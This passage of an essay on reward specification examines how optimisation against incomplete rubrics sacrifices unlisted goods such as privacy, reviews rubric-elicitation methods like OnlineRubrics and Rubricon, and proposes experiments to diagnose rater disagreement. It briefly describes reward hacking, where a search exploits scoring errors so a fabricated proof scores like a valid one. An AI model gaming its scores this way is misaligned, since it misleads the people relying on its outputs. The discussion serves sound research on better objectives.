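Here wᵢ is the weight the person gives the good, rᵢ is the objective's weight, and λ is how far the agent follows the objective rather than the person's own goals. With diminishing returns on effort, unlisted goods always get less effort than the person would want. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools, because tools interact. If every pair of tools can go wrong in its own way, ten tools give at least 55 things to evaluate, and a hundred give 5,050.

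### Outputs from a search and ordinary outputs

In ordinary outputs, an unlisted good such as privacy varies more or less by accident. A hard search sacrifices it wherever that raises the score, so a search for helpful replies will find many like reply A. When raters disagree about an output from such a search, an omitted good is therefore more likely to be the cause than when they disagree about an ordinary output.

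An omitted good is still only one possible cause of a split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single person and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. If all ten raters cared strongly about privacy and noticed the debts, they would all reject reply A. An omission divides raters when some care less about the missing good or haven't noticed its absence. It can also divide them if the search stopped while the loss was still small enough for lenient raters to accept.

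A search can also sharpen disputes about the weights on listed goods. Suppose λ = 0.8 and the objective gives kindness a weight of 0.2. For a rater whose own weight on kindness is 0.4, the agent acts on a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is 60% of what the rater wants. Omissions do the most damage, because the agent acts on only 20% of the rater's weight for an unlisted good, whatever that weight is. Wang and Huang's equations imply that a little more effort on the unlisted good would be worth three times as much to this rater as the same effort on kindness.

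Finally, the search may exploit mistakes in scoring. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts both omitted requirements and wrong assessments of listed ones as errors in an objective. It points out that an error that is rare in ordinary outputs can become common once a system selects for high scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. Such an objective may well list correctness but fail to measure it. Developers should check that the output deserves its scores on the existing criteria before they look for a missing one.

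Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to change the objective during the search. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the objective should list those two. Once all four levels reach 5, diversity and well-being are about to become the more sensitive pair, and the list should change. Their third theorem guarantees that an objective listing the most sensitive attributes will raise true utility, as long as the steps are small and the machine doesn't waste resources. But somebody has to know which attributes have become sensitive, which is difficult if nobody has thought of them yet.

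### New criteria from pairs of replies

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a language model to find new criteria while another model is in training. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts with a rubric that people have written for each question. At each training step it does the following:

1. The model in training writes eight replies to a question, and an earlier version of the model writes eight more.
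2. A second language model compares the replies in pairs, one from each version, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It has to base every new criterion on something in one of the two replies.
3. It gives each new criterion a positive weight and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. A third model grades the replies on the old and new criteria together, and these grades determine how the model in training changes.

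Rezaei and colleagues motivate this with a bound on the harm an incomplete rubric can do. Let g_U be the direction in which training on all the true criteria would push the model, and g_R the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ G × (sum of the absolute weights of the unlisted criteria)

where G measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Listing a missing criterion at its true weight shrinks the bound.

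The proof assumes one true set of weights. If two raters have different weights, adding a criterion that both care about can make the objective worse for one of them. Suppose that privacy is the only unlisted good, and that one rater gives it a weight of 0.15 and the other 0.05. If the developers list it at 0.15, the first rater's error falls from 0.15 to 0, but the second rater's rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

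Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on general questions and separately on expert science questions. They compared several rubrics:

| Criteria used in training | Score on human rubrics, general | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Score on human rubrics, expert | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
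| Plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single replies | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria drawn from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

All figures are percentages. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model chooses between two systems' answers, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. In the last row, the earlier version is the previous training step.

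The comparison with single replies suggests that showing a model two replies side by side helps it identify what a rubric lacks. But most of the gain on AlpacaEval seems to come from length, since the win rate rises by 8.6 points over human-written criteria alone but by only 2.4 after adjusting for length. Length was also the most common source of disagreement when Zhang and colleagues examined pairs that divided raters, so a judge that favors long answers is a poor guide to what everyone wants.

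An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how easily a new criterion can go wrong. A question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One reply adds that the product dissolves slightly in acid, which Rezaei and colleagues consider unnecessary, but a criterion against this remark would penalise a detail that some readers might want. Another reply adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they describe as a desirable quality missing from the rubric. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion for this remark would reward a mistake.

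Some other defences don't look for missing goods. Yang and colleagues describe Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but adds no criteria to it.

### Looking for gaps in a reply that passes every criterion

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, search for omissions before training. Their software, also called Rubricon, has a language model draft five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's replies from a weak model's. It then adds criteria in four ways. It borrows useful ones from the unused drafts, and it checks that the rubric covers everything the task explicitly asks for. The other two ways are probes:

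- In *negative probing*, a model writes the weakest plausible reply that still satisfies the whole rubric.
- In *completeness probing*, a model writes a good reply that satisfies the whole rubric.

In both cases, a separate model then reviews the reply. It sees the task but not the rubric, and lists specific things a careful expert would have included. A final model turns a complaint into a criterion only if the complaint is relevant, objective and not already covered. It must also check whether a good answer could fail the new criterion by taking a different approach.

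Finally, Rubricon prunes the rubric. It gives each criterion c a *strong–weak edge*:

e(c) = (share of the strong model's replies that pass) − (share of the weak model's replies that pass)

It deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that an evasive reply could pass too easily.

To evaluate the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight other models answer each task, some of them newer than the models used to build the rubrics. They ranked the answers by the generated rubric and by one that experts had written, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. These are the averages over four benchmarks after each stage of the first round:

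| Stage | Average number of criteria | Correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Criteria from other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Explicit requirements of the task | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Probe with a weak reply | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Probe with a good reply | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Simply merging all five drafts gave 0.402 with about 103 criteria, three times as many as in Rubricon's final rubrics, so the probes find things that more drafting doesn't. Deliberately bad replies revealed more than good ones, but the order of the stages may have mattered, since completeness probing came after negative probing and could only find what it had missed.

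### Shared goods and one reviewer's preferences

In both methods, a language model proposes the new criterion, and neither method shows that people share a concern for what the criterion measures. Tkachenko and colleagues tell their reviewers to ignore style, tone and "pure preferences", but this depends on the reviewing model correctly separating preferences from shared concerns. A complaint about a missing caveat, for example, can also be a matter of taste.

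Tkachenko and colleagues ran into this problem with human experts as well. In one experiment, a language model compared replies with an expert's answer and turned the differences into criteria. These criteria often treated details of that one answer as requirements, so they risked penalising correct answers that took a different approach. The researchers left this step out of the final method.

Pruning removes some idiosyncratic criteria. In one medical task, a user asks what to do about a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that this is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. A reply that said "could be anaphylaxis" passed, and one that said it was anaphylaxis failed. The second reply scored higher on the physicians' rubric, which had no criterion about certainty. After Rubricon pruned this criterion and several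 others, the correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925. This is an improvement only if the physicians' rubric was complete. If some physicians object to overconfident diagnoses, Rubricon removed a valid criterion that the physicians' rubric had omitted.

The strong–weak edge could cause the same problem for privacy. Suppose the strong model keeps the brother's debts private in two of five replies, and the weak model does so in two of three. The edge is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, and Rubricon would delete the criterion. This is quite likely if the strong model is strong because it was trained harder on the listed goods, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result implies. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics, it became more complete but less concise, so a criterion for conciseness would have had a negative edge between the trained model and the original.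 The final check for evasive replies also discourages criteria that begin with "does not", except for necessary safety rules.

Developers could find out whether a good is shared by asking a panel of people who had no part in proposing it. The panel would score outputs on the new criterion and give overall verdicts, and the developers would check whose verdicts the scores help predict. If the scores help predict the verdicts of most of the panel, the good is widely shared. If they help predict only the verdicts of the person who first complained, it is a personal preference, and the developers can decide whether to cater to it.

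### Separate treatments for ambiguity and disagreement

Chen and Zhang had people judge outputs before and after a change to the task. Their workflow, Judgment Sieve, starts by asking each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single number. An item's *ambiguity* is the average width of these ranges. Its *disagreement* depends on how much the ranges overlap compared with ranges placed at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, two raters who mark 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 are fairly sure but disagree (ambiguity 0.2, disagreement 0.2). Two raters who both mark 0.2–0.8 are unsure but agree (ambiguity 0.6, disagreement −0.4).

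Items with high ambiguity get more context, such as the comment a post was replying to. Items with high disagreement go to two or three people who discuss them and write a guideline for future raters. On the tenth of items with the most disagreement, these guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for toxic comments. Each tenth was only five items, and items chosen for being extreme tend to look less extreme when rated again, even without a guideline. However, adding context to the same items did not significantly reduce disagreement, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

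The guidelines don't show what caused the disagreement. One of them stated that remarks about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. Raters who follow it will agree more often even if half of them think it is wrong. The discussion instructions stated that there was no single correct guideline and that the opposite rule would also be valid. In case two of the loan example, a group could write "prefer the more practical reply" and the split would disappear from the data, even though the four objectors would still want more kindness.

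Judgment Sieve is good at separating unclear items from the rest. But when raters are each confident and their ratings are still far apart, a developer has to work out whether the disagreement comes from omitted goods, contested weights or different thresholds.

### Asking which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people more detailed questions about each choice. In their main example, a person chooses between two mushrooms, then says which one has the better colour, shape and weight, and which of these features mattered for the choice. The model assumes that the value of a mushroom is a weighted sum over its features, and it learns from both kinds of comparison:

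loss = (1 − β) × (error on whole mushrooms) + β × (error on single features)

The method also treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to their choice. If someone choosing between two mushrooms mentions only colour and shape, the method can swap the mushrooms' weights and add the new pair to the data with the same preference, without asking anyone. With k unmentioned features there are up to 2ᵏ − 1 such swaps, so five unmentioned features can turn one answer into 32. Peng and colleagues found that combining feature questions with swaps recovered people's preferences from fewer comparisons than using either alone, and that the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort.

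The assumption about unmentioned features is risky to apply to raters of AI outputs. A rater who objects to the debts may also care about kindness without saying so. The business students in Bond and colleagues' study left out more than half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. Peng and colleagues also point out that some preferences don't break down into features, as when a person prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about size or bounce.

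But the swaps make a good test if developers show them to the rater instead of assuming how the rater would judge them. If a rater says that only privacy mattered, the developers can swap the tone of the two replies and ask again. If the verdict changes, tone mattered as well.

### An experiment that separates the causes

The definitions of the five causes suggest a fuller experiment along these lines. It is an inference from the definitions, and none of the studies above has carried it out. It has four steps:

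1. **Change only the suspected good.** Developers rewrite reply A without the debts but with the same practical advice, tone and length. Raters score both versions on the listed criteria, to check that nothing else has changed.
2. **Name the concern to raters who accepted A.** A random half of them read that some people objected to the mention of the debts. The other half read about an irrelevant feature, such as the layout. Both halves then judge the reply again.
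3. **Add the criterion.** Developers define privacy, score past outputs on it, and fit each rater's weights again.
4. **Predict verdicts on new outputs.** They record the predictions before anyone rates the new outputs, some of which reveal private details and some of which don't.

Each cause predicts a different set of results:

| Cause | Objectors' response to A without the debts | Accepters' response when they hear of the concern | Effect of a privacy criterion on predictions |
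|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy is missing from the list | They accept it | Those who had overlooked the debts switch | Better for everyone who cares about privacy |
| Raters disagree about kindness | They still prefer the gentler reply | No more switching than in the other half | None, but individual weights on kindness help |
| Raters differ on whether the user had mentioned the debts | They accept it | They answer that the user already knew | Smaller once every item states what the user knew |
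| Raters have different thresholds | An equally large improvement elsewhere works as well | Little switching | None beyond what a separate cutoff for each rater achieves |
| Error | They change their minds as often when they see the original again | No more switching than in the other half | None |

The first step can't show whether reviewers disagree because of a missing criterion or because they read the reply differently, since removing the debts from the reply satisfies the objectors in both cases. To find out, developers can keep the original reply and add a line to the conversation in which the user lists the debts. Objectors who now accept the reply had assumed that the chatbot was revealing something new.

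Because a reply that protects privacy can also be kinder, developers should also write four versions of the reply, one gentle and one blunt that mention the debts, and one gentle and one blunt that don't. Raters who care mainly about privacy will reject both versions that mention the debts, and raters who care mainly about kindness will reject both blunt ones.

It is hard to change one good without changing the others. Advice that can't refer to the debts, for example, may really be less helpful. The raters' own scores are the best check on whether the other goods changed, because using other people's scores produced many false contradictions in Pan and colleagues' data. Oesterling and colleagues have already edited texts to test an explanation, using language models as raters, but the edits still have to be tried on people.

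Ten raters are also too few. If 30% of accepters switched after hearing about the debts and 10% switched after hearing about the layout, developers would need about 60 accepters in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The loan advice with privacy added

Suppose the experiment points to a missing criterion in case one, and the developers add privacy. Reply A scores 0.2 on it and reply B scores 1.0. They still have to choose a weight:

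| Weights (accuracy, helpfulness, kindness, privacy) | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20, 0 (the old objective) | 0.88 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.83 | B |
| 0.38, 0.38, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.846 | 0.81 | A |

On the old list, reply A dominated reply B. With privacy added, A is 0.2 ahead on helpfulness and 0.8 behind on privacy, so B wins whenever privacy counts for more than a quarter as much as helpfulness. The four objectors give privacy more weight than that, and some of the six accepters may too, once they have noticed the debts. The rest can agree that privacy belongs on the list and still choose A. Adding privacy fixes the omission, but the reviewers still disagree about how much it should count, so the developers have to decide whose weights to use.

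The scoring scale can decide which reply wins as easily as the weights can. If the developers decide that mentioning debts within a family is a minor breach and give reply A 0.6 for privacy instead of 0.2, its total under the second set of weights rises to 0.84 and it beats B. A seemingly technical definition of "private" therefore determines whether the result agrees with the four raters or the six.

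### Whether naming a concern creates it

In the second step of the experiment, a rater who was happy with reply A hears that other people minded the debts, and now minds them too. The developers conclude that the rater had overlooked privacy, but they may have planted the concern themselves, or the rater may just be telling the researchers what they seem to want to hear.

Chen and Zhang's results show this worry is reasonable. On the word pairs with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement but made raters significantly less sure of their answers. Under one guideline, for example, opposites such as light and dark counted as similar. Chen and Zhang think the guidelines made raters consider relationships between words that they would otherwise have ignored. The raters may have discovered a real ambiguity, or they may have become less sure only because the guidelines gave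 them more to consider.

The comparison with an irrelevant feature shows how many raters will change their answer after hearing any criticism. This solves only part of the problem, because privacy is a more respectable objection than layout. A second comparison could use a concern that sounds just as serious but doesn't apply to the reply, such as bias against an ethnic group. Raters who also adopt that concern are probably following the suggestion.

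Developers can also ask the same raters to judge new outputs some weeks later, without mentioning privacy. If the raters' concern is real, it should still affect their verdicts, and they should object more to a mention of a brother's debts than to a mention of his favourite football team. A rater who has merely learned that researchers dislike personal information will probably object to both.

The first step avoids the problem because it names nothing. The objectors rejected reply A before anyone mentioned privacy, so if they accept the version without the debts, suggestion can't explain the change. The case for an omission should therefore rest on the objectors' reactions. The accepters' reactions are more useful as evidence of how widely people share the concern.

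A concern that lasts and depends on the details may still have begun with the experiment. A rater who had never thought about the brother's side of the story might hear about it once and care from then on. Testing the rater's later verdicts cannot show whether the rater recognised an old value or acquired a new one. This may not matter much for choosing an objective if the developers want it to reflect what people think after considering the relevant facts. It matters more if they want it to reflect what users will notice and mind when they read the reply on their own.
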